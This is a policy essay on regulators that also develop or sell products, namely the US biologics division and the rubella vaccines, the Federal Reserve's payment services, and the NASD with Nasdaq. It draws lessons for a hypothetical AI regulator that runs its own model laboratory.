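Federal control of vaccines began after 13 children in St Louis died of tetanus in 1901. They had been given diphtheria antitoxin made from the blood of an infected horse, according to the FDA's *Science and the Regulation of Biological Products* (2002). In 1902 Congress passed the Biologics Control Act, which required makers of vaccines, serums and antitoxins to hold a federal licence and admit inspectors.

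The licensor gained more researchers after another disaster. In 1955 two batches of polio vaccine from Cutter Laboratories contained live virus, and more than 260 people caught polio. The government responded by turning a small control laboratory into a full division of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal medical research agency. The National Library of Medicine notes that the new division was to have more research staff and more capacity to test products and visit factories. The government therefore housed research and licensing together deliberately, for the sake of safety.

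### The Division's strain

Rubella, or German measles, is usually mild, but infection early in pregnancy can kill the fetus or cause deafness, blindness or heart defects in the child. An epidemic in 1964 and 1965 infected about 12.5 million Americans, and some 20,000 babies were born with defects. Paul Parkman had helped isolate the virus in 1961 at an army research institute. In 1963 the Division's director, Roderick Murray, hired him to start a rubella programme, and he began working with Harry Meyer, who was already on the staff.

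Parkman and Meyer weakened the virus by *passage*, which means growing it in a culture of cells, moving some of the virus to a fresh culture, and repeating this many times. As the virus adapts to those cells, it may become less harmful to people. They put it through 77 passages in kidney cells from African green monkeys, which took two years. They tested the result on monkeys and then on 34 children. None of the children developed rubella or infected their unvaccinated playmates. In 1966 they reported that they had the first effective experimental vaccine, and several of the Division's staff received cash awards for the work. The National Library of Medicine comments that such awards were not unusual but looked bad for an agency that regulated the vaccines it developed.

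The Division gave HPV-77 to two companies and did not manufacture or sell vaccines itself. Merck adapted the strain further with five passages in duck embryo cells, and Philips-Roxane did so with twelve in dog kidney cells. In June 1969 Merck received the first American licence for a rubella vaccine, according to the National Library of Medicine. The Division was thus closer to a safety laboratory than to a full laboratory. An AI regulator would be in a similar position if its researchers invented a safer way to train models and gave it to developers, and the regulator then had to license the resulting models.

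### Plotkin's strain

Stanley Plotkin, a virologist at the Wistar Institute in Philadelphia, isolated RA 27/3 from the kidney of an aborted fetus with rubella. He grew it only in human cells, using a supply of fetal cells that colleagues at Wistar had learned to multiply and freeze. He kept the cultures at 30°C so that the virus would adapt to the cold and grow less well in a warm body. About 25 passages weakened the virus enough, and Plotkin believes the low number helped preserve its ability to provoke immunity.

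Between 1967 and 1969, researchers tried the RA 27/3 strain in seven countries, including the United States, with encouraging results. But Plotkin (2011) recalls in *History of Rubella Vaccines and the Recent History of Cell Culture* that no American manufacturer would take it. Wellcome in Britain and the Institut Mérieux in France developed it instead, and Britain licensed it on 29 December 1970. Some reviews, including *Vaccines Through Centuries* (Hajj Hussein, Chams and colleagues, 2015) and *Two centuries of vaccination*, wrongly credit the strain to Maurice Hilleman, who ran Merck's vaccine research and later brought it to the American market.

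### How the strains compared

*Past as Prologue* (2022) collects the results of many studies. It is by Dixon, Reef and colleagues at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency.

| | HPV-77 (Merck's duck embryo version) | RA 27/3 |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccinated people who developed antibodies | 95% | 95–100% |
| Protection during outbreaks | 65–94% | More than 95% |
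| Vaccinated people reinfected when exposed to wild virus | 40–100% (any HPV-77 version, or Cendehill, another early strain) | 3–10% |

The early trials mainly measured the share of people who developed antibodies, which was nearly the same for both strains. In eight comparative studies, RA 27/3 produced two to four times as much antibody per person as HPV-77. The practical difference appeared when vaccinated people were exposed to the virus. Their risk with HPV-77 ranged from nearly the same as with RA 27/3 to at least seven times as high.

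HPV-77 also had worse side effects. The dog kidney version caused so many complaints, including carpal tunnel syndrome, that it left the market. Children tolerated Merck's version well, but it often gave adult women joint pain or arthritis, and women who might become pregnant most needed protection.

Even so, HPV-77 was a useful vaccine. Americans relied mainly on it and Cendehill in the 1970s, when an average of about 106 babies a year were born with rubella damage, by Plotkin's figures. Between 1980 and 1985, after RA 27/3 had replaced them, the average was about 20. The better strain may explain some of the drop, but the United States also began vaccinating older age groups in 1978, so it is hard to tell how much.

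### Was it favouritism?

In a 2017 interview published in *Life in vaccine science* (Musa, 2018), Plotkin said the Division's scientists "obviously had an advantage" because they worked for the body that issued licences. He is hardly neutral, since his strain had lost the American race, but he has a specific story to support the claim.

Merck had been developing its own strain, Benoit, named after the child it came from. In Plotkin's account, Benoit provoked a better immune response than HPV-77, but Mary Lasker, of the Lasker Foundation, pressed Hilleman to adopt the government's strain. Plotkin says Hilleman told him this was because it would be easier to license. But in his own chapter of the same book, Hilleman writes that Lasker wanted Merck to concentrate on a single vaccine because it could finish one sooner than two and another epidemic seemed to be coming. Both accounts may be true,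 since an easier licence would also have saved time.

If Plotkin is right, Merck dropped a promising alternative because it expected an easier path to approval with the regulator's own strain. That strain therefore gained an advantage before anyone at the Division had made an unfair decision. Checking the Division's decisions would not reveal such favouritism, because there would be no rejected application to examine. An AI developer might likewise adopt the regulator's published training method instead of a better one of its own because it expected fewer questions.

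Another explanation is that many scientists feared human cells might carry an unknown virus or turn cancerous. The fear was reasonable at the time, because researchers had unexpectedly found SV40, a virus that can make cells behave like cancer cells, in monkey kidney cultures not long before. Plotkin thought this discovery favored human cells, because fresh animal tissue could bring in a new infection each time, whereas a laboratory could test one stock of human cells thoroughly, freeze it and use it for years. "Better the devil we know, than the devil we don't," said the head of the American agency, who still preferred animal cells.

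He had support from people with nothing to gain. Albert Sabin, who had developed the live polio vaccine but had not worked on rubella, attacked the use of human cells at a rubella conference on the NIH campus in February 1969. By his own account, Plotkin answered Sabin point by point and received an ovation, so a good part of the audience seems to have been ready to accept human cells. British officials were also ready to accept them.

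The Division also licensed Cendehill, an outside strain that Smith-Kline had developed in rabbit kidney cells. Hajj Hussein and colleagues date the American licence to 1969, although Dixon and colleagues leave open that it came in 1970. The Division would have had little reason to admit a competitor so soon if it had been determined to protect HPV-77. Britain, which had developed none of the three strains, also started with Cendehill. According to a British text in *Heilbrigðisskýrslur* (1969), Iceland's public health reports, British trials had found that all three strains produced satisfactory antibody responses, and Cendehill became available for general use in January 1970.

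This makes simple favouritism less likely, but it does not fully clear the Division. HPV-77 and Cendehill both grew in animal cells, the kind its own scientists had used. The scientists may have favoured a familiar method more than their own product, a form of own-design bias that an outsider would find harder to recognise. The federal standards for rubella vaccine also reflected this preference. They named duck embryo and rabbit kidney cultures until an amendment reported in the Pink Sheet's *Vaccine regs amended* allowed other cells. An AI regulator could do the same by writing its standards around one type of model. It would be fairer to specify what a model must do in tests and leave the design to the applicant.

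For years no American company was willing to develop RA 27/3, and the Division could not have licensed a vaccine that nobody submitted. But companies were unlikely to pay for large trials if they thought the regulator distrusted human cells, so the lack of an application does not show that the Division had no part in the delay.

In studies published from 1973 onwards, researchers deliberately exposed vaccinated people to rubella and found that RA 27/3 protected them better. The virologist Dorothy Horstmann then confirmed this for natural exposure. Plotkin remembers Hilleman telephoning in about 1978 to say that Horstmann had convinced him to switch. In a letter apparently dated 15 September 1978, the FDA (1978) accepted Merck's use of the strain in three vaccines, though Plotkin and the CDC researchers date the American licence to 1979.

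The reference numbers on that letter begin with 76 and 77. If these stand for years, Merck applied earlier than Plotkin remembers and the FDA took about two years to agree. Even so, most of the delay would have come before anyone asked for a licence. The rubella case is fairly good evidence that a regulator's own design can attract manufacturers and narrow their choices, but rather weak evidence that its officials blocked a rival.

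### Vaccines that did not work

The case against the Division is stronger for vaccines it had not developed. In 1971 Senator Abraham Ribicoff, who chaired a subcommittee on government organisation, asked the General Accounting Office (GAO) to look into the Division's work. The GAO's *Problems Involving the Effectiveness of Vaccines* (1972) reports that, in the view of the Division's own director, 75 of the 263 products the Division had licensed were not generally recognised as effective. Thirty-two vaccines containing ingredients not recognised as effective were on sale at the end of 1971. One was used to treat eye infections by giving patients a fever of up to 104°F (40°C).

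All 75 products dated from before 1962, when Congress began to require proof that new drugs worked. The Division did not think it could apply this requirement to vaccines. Its doubts had a long history. Coleman (2017), in *Early Developments in the Regulation of Biologics*, explains that the 1902 Act gave the Public Health Service no authority to refuse a licence to an ineffective product. The Service therefore interpreted the Act narrowly, so that fewer worthless medicines would carry a government licence.

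But the health department's lawyers told the Division several times that the 1962 rules covered vaccines too, and that the Secretary of Health could simply give it the power to enforce them. In July 1969 the director wrote that he doubted he could hold old products to new standards. He was also "quite reluctant" to ask for the power, because the request would give a new opening to people who wanted to merge the Division with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulated drugs.

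So concern for the Division's independence helped keep doubtful vaccines on the market. This had nothing to do with HPV-77, but a successor regulator with a laboratory might likewise avoid asking for a power it needed if the request would reopen the argument over whether it should have a laboratory.

The GAO also examined 221 lots of influenza vaccine that the Division had released between 1966 and 1968, and found that 130 fell below the Division's standards for strength. The manufacturers' own tests had shown this for 115 of those lots, and only the Division's tests had shown it for the other 15. One manufacturer reported that all three virus strains in a lot were at full strength or above. The Division measured them at 0.8, 15 and 12 per cent but still released the lot.

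The Division replied that it used its tests to check whether manufacturers could test reliably, not to decide on individual lots. The head of the laboratory rightly added that results varied widely on the standard test, which measured how well a vaccine protected mice. But when he tested 55 of the weak lots by a better method, 48 failed again. In July 1968 he had warned the director that, with one exception, the manufacturers' first lots that year showed no attempt to make their vaccines stronger. The GAO found no sign that the Division released weak lots in 1969 or 1970, although manufacturers submitted only one weak lot in those years.

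The Division's laboratory detected many weak vaccines, but a bad result did not stop a release. The GAO recommended that the Division hold back any lot that failed either its own test or the manufacturer's. An AI regulator's laboratory would need similar authority, or at least the officials who overruled it should have to explain why in writing.

### A critic inside the Division

J. Anthony Morris, who worked on influenza vaccines at the Division, believed there was no reliable proof that the vaccines prevented the disease. In the early 1970s he and his lawyer, James Turner, drew up a list of what they considered blunders in the testing and licensing of vaccines. They sent the list to Ribicoff, who published it.

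A panel appointed by the government found "only a few minor irregularities" and no risk to the public, according to Bangor Daily News' *Vaccine expert J. Anthony Morris dies at 95* (2014). The panel also described serious personnel problems and saw the complaints as the latest in a long series. The GAO's figures on weak lots make the panel's verdict look too generous. The GAO found conflicting studies on whether the vaccine worked at all. One reported 73 per cent fewer hospital admissions among trainees at a military base, and another found no protection. Morris had good grounds for doubt, but he claimed more than the evidence supported.

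The agency pursued disciplinary charges against Morris for years. Turner said they included returning library books late. The agency dismissed Morris in July 1976. He disputed the dismissal, and in 1980 he had to retire, though he kept his pension. Morris may well have been a difficult colleague, but a regulator that does research especially needs a safe way for its scientists to challenge licensing decisions, since they are often the first to see that a product is weak.

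### The transfer to the FDA

On 1 July 1972 the health department moved the Division to the FDA and renamed it the Bureau of Biologics. The National Library of Medicine says the move was meant to resolve the tension between developing vaccines and regulating them, but the regulator's own history attributes it to the Division's failure to review whether the products it regulated worked, which the FDA was already doing for drugs.

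The regulator's explanation fits the events better. The Division received the power to enforce effectiveness in February 1972, in the middle of the Senate's inquiry, and lost its independence less than five months later. The move also did little to resolve the conflict of roles. All 258 employees stayed on the NIH campus and kept the same colleagues, so the people who developed vaccines and the people who licensed them still worked together, under a new parent agency. If the government had mainly wanted to separate the two jobs, it could have moved only the licensing staff and left the researchers at the NIH.

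Harry Meyer, one of the two developers of HPV-77, became the Bureau's director and stayed until 1987. Parkman later headed the regulator as well. The FDA accepted RA 27/3 while Meyer was in charge of vaccines, and RA 27/3 then replaced HPV-77. The makers of other strains might understandably have worried about his role, but either he could judge a rival on its merits or the evidence had become too strong to resist. His record at least shows that a regulator can give up its own design, although it took most of a decade.

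### Researchers who review applications

The FDA kept the arrangement under which some of its scientists both do laboratory work and judge applications. These *researcher-reviewers* work in what is now the Center for Biologics Evaluation and Research (CBER). Their role goes beyond the confirmatory research of the nuclear regulators, because the person who runs experiments on a type of product may also help decide whether a company can sell it. At the American nuclear regulator, licensing staff seemed to ignore letters from the research office. The arrangement would appeal to an AI regulator because researcher-reviewers can use their own findings when they judge applications.

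The agency's laboratories have been most useful when they worked on tests and standards. In 1944 Margaret Pittman, a scientist at the laboratory that later became the Division, developed a way to measure the strength of whooping cough vaccine. By 1949 manufacturers were selling vaccine that had passed a test of strength as well as tests of safety and sterility. A list of past achievements in CBER's newsletter includes standards for blood products and tests for fever-causing substances in them.

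Allergy treatments, a later example, show what the Bureau could do once it had both a laboratory and the power to demand effectiveness. Companies were selling hundreds of extracts of substances such as pollen for doctors to inject into patients, with no standards for any of them. In the 1970s the Bureau's scientists worked out how to measure an extract's activity in the laboratory and linked the results to its effect on people. A scientific review then found that about 240 of the products on sale in the 1980s had no activity. Removing them from the market took about ten years.

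Most of these examples come from the agency's own histories, written partly to celebrate its centenary. They show that its scientists developed valuable methods, though outside researchers might have done the same. It remains unclear from them whether researcher-reviewers make better licensing decisions than full-time reviewers with good access to a laboratory. Answering that would require comparing the two groups' decisions on similar products.

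Conflict-of-interest rules also have a gap here. American law generally forbids officials to decide matters that affect their own finances. That would cover a reviewer with shares in Merck, but Parkman and Meyer's main stake in HPV-77 was professional pride, which is much harder to give up than shares. A stricter rule would bar anyone who had worked on a design from judging it or its competitors. In a small field this could exclude the people who understand the application best, so the regulator might have to let them give evidence and leave the decision to others.

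A regulator could avoid much of the problem by letting its scientists develop tests but not products. With rubella, that would have meant giving up the first effective experimental vaccine soon after an epidemic had harmed thousands of babies. But the loss would probably have been small, because by the end of 1967 Merck, Smith-Kline and Plotkin all had their own strains. Without HPV-77, Merck might have stayed with its strain, Benoit.

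## The Federal Reserve as operator and supervisor in payments

The Division of Biologics Standards gave its rubella strain to manufacturers and never sold a vaccine. A successor regulator with a full laboratory would probably sell access to its models, competing with the companies it licenses. The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the American central bank, has been in a similar position for decades, because it supervises banks and also sells them the service of moving money between banks. Its largest competitor in that business, The Clearing House, belongs to large banks that the Fed supervises.

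When Congress created the Fed in 1913, it gave the new central bank the power to clear cheques nationwide because private payments had broken down. In the panic of 1907, many banks and clearinghouses refused cheques drawn on certain other banks, and some solvent banks failed as a result, as the Government Accountability Office's *Payment Services* (2016) recounts.

The Fed consists of a Board of Governors in Washington, which is a federal agency, and twelve regional Reserve Banks. The Board writes rules and oversees the Reserve Banks, which sell payment services and also examine banks on the Board's behalf. The Reserve Banks clear cheques, run a network called the automated clearing house (ACH) for small and regular payments such as wages and bills, and operate Fedwire for large, urgent transfers. By 2016 their only competitor in ACH payments and large transfers was The Clearing House. Few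 other countries combine so much in one institution. A 2003 study of 13 foreign jurisdictions found that most of their central banks ran a system for large transfers, but only those of Belgium and Germany also cleared cheques and ran a retail network.

### Charging what a private firm would have to charge

Until 1980, the Reserve Banks provided services to their member banks for free. That year, the Monetary Control Act opened the services to all banks and credit unions and required the Fed to charge for them. Over the long run, the fees must cover all direct and indirect costs, including some that only a private firm would have. The Act also requires the Board to consider competition and ensure adequate service nationwide. The Board may therefore price a service below cost to keep it available everywhere, but it must announce that it is doing so.

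The *private sector adjustment factor* accounts for the costs a private firm would have. The Board estimates what such a firm would pay in interest, taxes and returns to shareholders, and adds the total to the costs the fees must cover. It also adds a share of its own expenses for supervising the payment services, an actual cost that the Reserve Banks' accounts leave out.

In an invented example, a public operator handles 100 million payments a year, spends $100 million running the service, and uses equipment worth $200 million. If it charges only enough to cover its spending, each payment costs $1.00. A private firm with the same running costs would also have to finance the equipment. Suppose it borrows $100 million at 5 per cent and raises the other $100 million from shareholders who expect a 12 per cent return after tax. At a tax rate of 20 per cent, it must make a pre-tax profit of $15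 million to leave shareholders $12 million.

| | Public operator without the adjustment | Private firm, or public operator with the adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Running costs | $100 million | $100 million |
| Interest | – | $5 million |
| Return to shareholders | – | $12 million |
| Tax | – | $3 million |
| Total | $100 million | $120 million |
| Price per payment | $1.00 | $1.20 |

Without the adjustment, the public operator could undercut the private firm by 20 cents without being any more efficient. The public would be subsidising every payment, because it would receive no return on the $200 million of capital it had supplied. If the private firm found a way to run the service for $90 million, it could charge $1.10, which would undercut the adjusted public price of $1.20 but not the unadjusted price of $1.00.

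The Fed's actual adjustment was $150 million in 2002 and $13 million in 2016, after the cheque business had shrunk. For 2026 it is $34.1 million, according to the Federal Reserve Board's *Federal Reserve Bank Services* (2025).

The result depends heavily on the method. In 2005 the Board stopped averaging three estimates of the return shareholders would expect and kept only one. The adjustment that year was $90.8 million, whereas the old method would have produced $161 million. The Board had respectable reasons, since the remaining estimate was simpler and widely accepted, and the old method could have given a lower figure in other years. Three finance experts whom GAO consulted found the current approach reasonable, but the Federal Reserve, as an operator, was still choosing the formula that set its own prices.

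How the Fed divides shared costs among its payment services matters even more. In 2014 the services cost over $410 million to run, and 78 per cent of this went on shared support such as software development, information security and help desks. GAO judged the Fed's accounting system to be well designed, but found that no outside firm had tested it in detail since 1984 and recommended regular external audits.

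By its own accounts the Fed has met the Act's requirement. The Board measures the long run over ten years, and the Reserve Banks recovered at least 97.9 per cent of their costs in every ten-year period between 1996 and 2015. From 2015 to 2024 they recovered 103.5 per cent.

The duty to recover costs, which bars subsidies, has also led the Reserve Banks to compete harder, including for the large customers their competitors most want. They have offered volume discounts to large customers and cheaper cheque clearing to banks that also send them most of their ACH payments. GAO's *Federal Reserve System* (2000) reports that some paid bonuses to their sales staff. In 2016, several competitors told GAO that the Fed should serve only as a provider of last resort. Fed staff replied that the large customers would then leave, and the small ones could not cover the costs alone.

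### Writing rules for a competitor

For most of the twentieth century the Reserve Banks had a legal advantage that no pricing formula could remove. They could present a cheque to any bank and get the money the same day without paying a fee. Private banks that collected cheques usually had to pay a fee for same-day payment, and bankers told GAO that these fees raised their collection costs by 18 to 40 per cent. In 1992 the Board adopted a rule giving private collecting banks free same-day payment if they presented their cheques by eight in the morning. The Reserve Banks then lost business to these banks.

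This is good evidence that a regulator can rule against its own product, though the Board took twelve years after the Monetary Control Act to do it. The Reserve Banks also kept a later deadline, generally 2 p.m. The Board suggested giving private collectors the same deadline, but most commenting banks and businesses objected because late cheques would complicate their cash management.

When the Board writes rules for cheque collection, it treats the Reserve Banks like any other interested party. They may comment when the Board invites it, but they have no further access to its deliberations. Board staff told GAO that they had consulted Reserve Bank staff when they first drafted these rules in the 1980s, and learned only with experience to limit their involvement.

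The arrangement had a large gap in ACH payments. The Board did not regulate that network, so the Reserve Banks set their terms in contracts with customers. In 2000 they had about 85 per cent of the market, and private operators had to use the Reserve Banks' network to reach most recipients, so the contracts also governed competitors' fees and deadlines. Because the contracts were not regulations, Board and Reserve Bank staff could work on them together. An AI regulator could likewise exclude its laboratory from formal rule-making but let it shape the technical terms on which other developers connect to a shared testing system.

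The Clearing House's more recent complaint is about safety rules. In 2014 the Board tightened its requirements for payment systems whose failure could threaten the financial system, which include The Clearing House's network for large transfers. The company must have a plan for recovering from a crisis or closing down in an orderly way, and hold enough liquid assets to carry out the plan or cover six months of operating costs, whichever requires more. The Clearing House estimated that complying had raised its operating costs by 10 per cent.

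The Board made Fedwire charge customers as though it held a similar six-month reserve, which added $265,000 to its costs for 2016. But it did not require Fedwire to have a closure plan, reasoning that the central bank would support the service in a crisis. That is a sensible reason, and Fedwire has burdens of its own, such as maintaining manual procedures in case its computers fail. Still, GAO thought the Fed should consider including the cost of a closure plan in its prices, since a private firm would have had to pay for one.

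### Keeping examiners away from sales staff

The Fed also has to stop its sales staff from using what its examiners learn about competitors. Under standards the Board issued in 1984, nobody who works on payment services may also be responsible for supervising banks, lending to them or setting monetary policy. The only exceptions are the president and first vice president of each Reserve Bank, who oversee all of these activities.

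Examiners may give confidential information to payment staff only to serve an important supervisory purpose, protect the payment system or protect the Reserve Bank's own assets. Senior management must also approve, and the recipient must need the information. The Fed also restricts access to databases of examination reports. At some Reserve Banks, payment staff may not tell their colleagues which banks are customers, so that an examiner cannot favour a bank for buying the Fed's services.

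These rules need constant upkeep. In 2015 payment sales staff suggested integrating other departments' software more closely with the system that banks use to make payments, which would have been more convenient for customers. A memorandum reminded them that the Fed had separated the programs on purpose. Some employees also have to work on both sides of the separation. The teams that protect a Reserve Bank from credit losses see confidential reports on weak banks, and sometimes have to tell payment staff to limit what such a bank can do with its account.

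### What the auditors found

GAO looked for breaches of these separations in 2000 and found none. In 2016 it interviewed 24 users and providers of payment services, including the five largest banks. Ten of the twelve users and nine of the twelve competing providers had no concerns about how the Fed managed its different roles.

Two institutions reported exceptions. One, a competitor, said Fed staff had told some banks that sending too few payments over either of the two ACH networks could count against them in supervision. The other said Fed payment staff had hinted at negative consequences when it moved its cheque clearing to a private provider. The Fed later became that institution's main supervisor and, the institution said, treated it properly.

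The Board recalled one complaint in five years, which alleged that a Reserve Bank salesperson had told a bank that buying the Fed's services would help it comply with regulations. The Board could not investigate properly because the complaint lacked details, but it reminded sales staff of the policy. A competitor without regulatory powers could not have made that sales pitch. A few such remarks could influence customers without leaving a trace for auditors, so the clean record is reassuring but not conclusive.

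Between 2001 and 2013, the Reserve Banks' share of the ACH payments that banks sent fell from 86 to 49 per cent, then recovered to about 55 per cent by 2015. Their share of large transfers fell from about 64 per cent in 2001 to 51 per cent in 2015. A regulator using its powers to crush competitors would hardly have lost so much business. GAO concluded that the Fed's presence had generally lowered prices for users. But The Clearing House said the low prices left too little profit to fund research, and Fed staff told GAO they were not convinced the country needed two ACH operators.

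### FedNow

FedNow is the Fed's service for instant payments, which reach the recipient within seconds at any time of day. The Clearing House was already running an instant-payment network when the Fed considered building its own.

By then the Fed had spent years organising the industry's discussion of faster payments. In 2013 it published a paper on the weaknesses of American payments, including the lack of a real-time service that everyone could use. It then convened task forces of banks, payment companies, businesses and consumers, which drew up criteria for judging proposals. This was useful work for a central bank, but the Fed was organising discussions about a market in which it would later compete.

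The Fed's own policy required it to examine whether, by offering a new service, it would exploit its legal powers or dominant position at the expense of competitors. The Monetary Control Act also applies to new services, so the Fed had to expect fees to cover their costs in the long run.

American Action Forum's *How The Federal Reserve's Automated Clearing House Informs The Fed's Proposed Real-Time* (2019) argued that the Fed's ACH prices had fallen for twenty years without matching savings in cost. The Forum suspected the Fed of undercutting private providers, to the benefit of the largest banks. The Fed reports recovering 101.6 per cent of its ACH costs between 2015 and 2024, which weakens the charge, but that figure depends on how the Fed divides its shared costs.

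The Board went ahead with FedNow in August 2019 and launched it in July 2023. FedFin's *Federal Reserve Instant-Payment System* (2020) warned that delays to FedNow, combined with its market power, could hold up stimulus payments to poorer households. A public operator can slow a market even before launching its product if banks wait for that product instead of joining a private network.

FedNow handled 5,140,518 payments between January and August 2025. The Federal Reserve Board expected the service to cost $235.1 million to run that year, nearly half as much as all its established payment services together. If payments continued at the same pace, the cost would be roughly $30 a payment. Banks pay almost none of this because the Fed has waived the monthly participation fee and charges nothing for a bank's first 2,500 transactions each month. It planned to keep both discounts through 2026.

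The Board can do this because it reports FedNow separately from its established services and does not hold it to the ten-year standard. It argues that recovering the costs so soon would make prices prohibitively high or very unstable, and says it will wait until revenues and costs settle. The Fed set a precedent in the 1980s, when it subsidised the ACH network for a few years. The network grew into a large market in which The Clearing House now has a substantial share.

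Private firms also sell new products at a loss, but their investors eventually want the money back. The Board decides when FedNow is mature enough to count toward cost recovery. Until then, the adjustment factor gives The Clearing House little protection, because adding taxes and profit to FedNow's costs doesn't affect customers who use it for free.

The Board also controls some of the rules for FedNow. On 1 December 2026 it finalised a rule that lets American banks and credit unions send money over the service through intermediaries (Federal Reserve Board, 2026). The change may well be good for customers. It also makes the Board's own product more useful, and the Board made it using its powers as a regulator.

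### A regulator that sells its own models

A successor regulator with a full laboratory could adopt much of this system. It could publish its prices, set them high enough to cover the taxes and profit that a private developer would have to cover, and offer every customer the same terms. It could forbid its sales staff to mention licensing and keep its laboratory out of rule-making. If the regulator were an international body, it would also need an outside auditor with real access, because it would have no equivalent of Congress to send one.

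The pricing rules would work less well for AI than for payments. The Fed can average its costs over ten years because cheques and bank transfers change slowly. Frontier models change much faster, so a regulator could describe almost every model it sold as a new service not yet ready to recover its costs. A treaty would have to set a deadline for recovering them, perhaps by requiring each model's revenue to pay for its training before the laboratory could start on a larger model.

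The adjustment also depends on the value of the operator's assets. Governments would have paid for the consortium's early models and research during the monopoly, and accountants would have no market price for them. If the accountants valued these assets at zero, the regulator would owe no return on them and could undercut licensees who had to pay for their own research. If they valued the assets at full cost, the regulator's models might be too expensive to sell.

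Correct prices would still not protect licensees' secrets. The Fed's examiners see a bank's loans and controls, which would be of little help to someone designing a payment network, but an AI regulator's auditors would see how a licensee trains its models, which is what a rival laboratory would most like to know. Separate databases can keep documents apart, but an auditor who later joins the regulator's laboratory would still remember a promising method. The regulator might have to bar such moves for a year or more. Even then, the head of the organisation would be in charge of both the auditors and the laboratory, just as the president of a Reserve Bank is in charge of both supervision and payment services.

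Pricing rules also would not stop the regulator from writing safety standards that suited its own models. It could excuse itself from a burdensome requirement because governments backed it, as the Board excused Fedwire from having a closure plan. In AI, such exemptions could cover testing or security and matter far more than a small difference in price. The simplest remedy would be to hold the regulator's models to every safety requirement and have another body check that they comply.

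Selling a service also makes it harder to give up. In 1998 a committee of senior Fed executives considered whether the Reserve Banks should stop handling cheques and ACH payments. They decided that leaving the cheque business would disrupt the system and bring little long-term benefit, and that staying in ACH would help the move to electronic payments. They may have been right, since thousands of small banks relied on these services, but they were judging their own institution's business. By contrast, the regulator of American securities dealers sold Nasdaq, the stock market it had built.

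## NASD, Nasdaq and the FINRA model for frontier AI

The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) began work in 1939 as a private body through which American securities dealers regulated one another. Its members traded shares directly with each other rather than on an exchange. NASD wrote the rules, decided which firms could join, and punished those that broke the rules. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervised it.

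In 1971, at the SEC's request, the NASD set up Nasdaq, an electronic market that connected dealers by telephone and computer (Congressional Research Service, *Nasdaq's Pursuit of Exchange Status and an Initial Public Offering*). By 1996 it was the second largest stock market in the United States, with nearly 6,000 securities worth over $1 trillion. The NASD owned Nasdaq and was also its main regulator.

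The firms that the NASD regulated also governed it. Its by-laws guaranteed them a majority on the board, and local committees of dealers brought charges against other dealers, judged the cases and voted on applicants.

### The missing eighths

In the early 1990s most Nasdaq prices moved in eighths of a dollar. Dealers called *market makers* each displayed a price to buy a share and a higher price to sell it. The gap between the highest buying price and the lowest selling price was the *inside spread*, and small investors usually had to accept it. If those prices were $20½ and $20¾, someone who bought 1,000 shares and immediately sold them would lose $250. The average stock had eleven market makers, so competition should have kept the gap small.

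Christie and Schultz (1994), in *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, examined 100 actively traded Nasdaq stocks. If market makers had used every fraction equally, about half of their quotes would have ended in an odd eighth, such as ⅛ or ⅜. They almost never quoted odd eighths for 70 of the stocks, including Apple, so the inside spread in those stocks was at least 25 cents when it could have been 12.5. Trading volume and other likely influences on spreads did not explain the pattern, and this raised the suspicion that market makers were tacitly colluding.

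The SEC opened a formal inquiry that autumn and went through thousands of hours of recorded telephone calls. It found that market makers followed an unwritten rule to quote a stock only in even eighths if dealers in it usually kept their own buying and selling prices at least 75 cents apart. Before May 1994, more than 80 per cent of the American stocks on Nasdaq's main list fitted the rule. Traders who broke it got angry calls, and some dealers refused to do business with them. A trader with 35 years' experience testified that there was "no earthly good reason" for the rule economically.

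The best evidence came from Instinet, a private trading system whose prices the public could not see. The same market makers used odd and even eighths almost equally there for the same stocks, and about 85 per cent of their prices were better than the best on Nasdaq. *Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd-eighth quotes*, a later article with nearly the same title as the original study, argues that the economic characteristics of each stock explain the pattern without collusion. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the telephone calls and the prices on Instinet. But the Justice Department found no evidence of an express agreement among all the dealers, who did not need one because each of them earned more as long as the others kept to the custom.

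By 1990 the NASD knew of facts pointing to this custom, but it did not investigate properly. It was also lax in requiring market makers to honour the prices they displayed and report their trades on time. Some smaller members complained that it pursued them because market makers disliked the way they traded. In August 1996 the SEC censured the NASD, which neither admitted nor denied the findings.

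The NASD had two conflicts of interest because it owned a market and was run by the firms it regulated. The SEC's report mentions the association's corporate goals but gives far more space to the influence of market makers. The case is therefore stronger evidence that regulated firms can capture their regulator than that owning a business corrupts one. An AI regulator that had sold its laboratory could still be captured by the companies it regulated.

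Two academics used price data to expose the custom after the NASD had ignored it for years. An AI regulator could give outsiders a similar chance by publishing licensees' test results in enough detail to reveal odd patterns.

### Two subsidiaries under one parent

In November 1994, the NASD's board asked a committee under Warren Rudman, a former senator, to review how the association governed itself and oversaw Nasdaq, but did not let it examine the matters the SEC was already investigating. The committee reported in September 1995 that the NASD had blurred the line between regulating dealers and overseeing a stock market. The board was poorly placed to control Nasdaq, and a Trading Committee that mainly represented market makers had filled the gap. Rudman's committee advised the NASD to put regulation and the market into separate subsidiaries and to give the public at least half the seats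 on all three boards.

The NASD followed most of this advice in 1996, creating NASD Regulation and The Nasdaq Stock Market as subsidiaries. Under the plan in the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Notice of Filing and Order Granting Temporary Accelerated Approval* (1996), the parent company elected both subsidiaries' directors, settled disputes between them, ran their shared technology, and could reject any decision either of them made. The separation was still internal, although each subsidiary now had its own legal identity and board.

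The new boards were also less independent than they looked. The plan required a majority of "non-industry" governors on the parent's board, but that category included executives of Nasdaq-listed companies and former dealers after three years out of the business. The board could have as few as two governors with no material business ties to a dealer or the NASD. An AI regulator's charter that reserved seats for independent members would need a stricter definition of independence, or licensees' customers and recent employees could fill those seats.

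Other changes probably did more for investors. The NASD promised to spend $100 million over five years on surveillance and enforcement, and the SEC began imposing new rules in January 1997 on how dealers handled orders. The most important rule, according to Simaan, Weaver and Whitcomb (2003), added the prices that market makers posted on systems such as Instinet to Nasdaq's public display, so dealers could no longer offer one another better prices in private.

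### From the NASD to FINRA

The NASD began selling Nasdaq in 2000 and gave up the last of its stake in 2006. In 2007 it merged with the part of the New York Stock Exchange that regulated its member firms to form the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that the industry funds and the SEC oversees. FINRA was formed only after the NASD had sold Nasdaq, so people who propose a FINRA for AI are proposing a regulator that has already divested.

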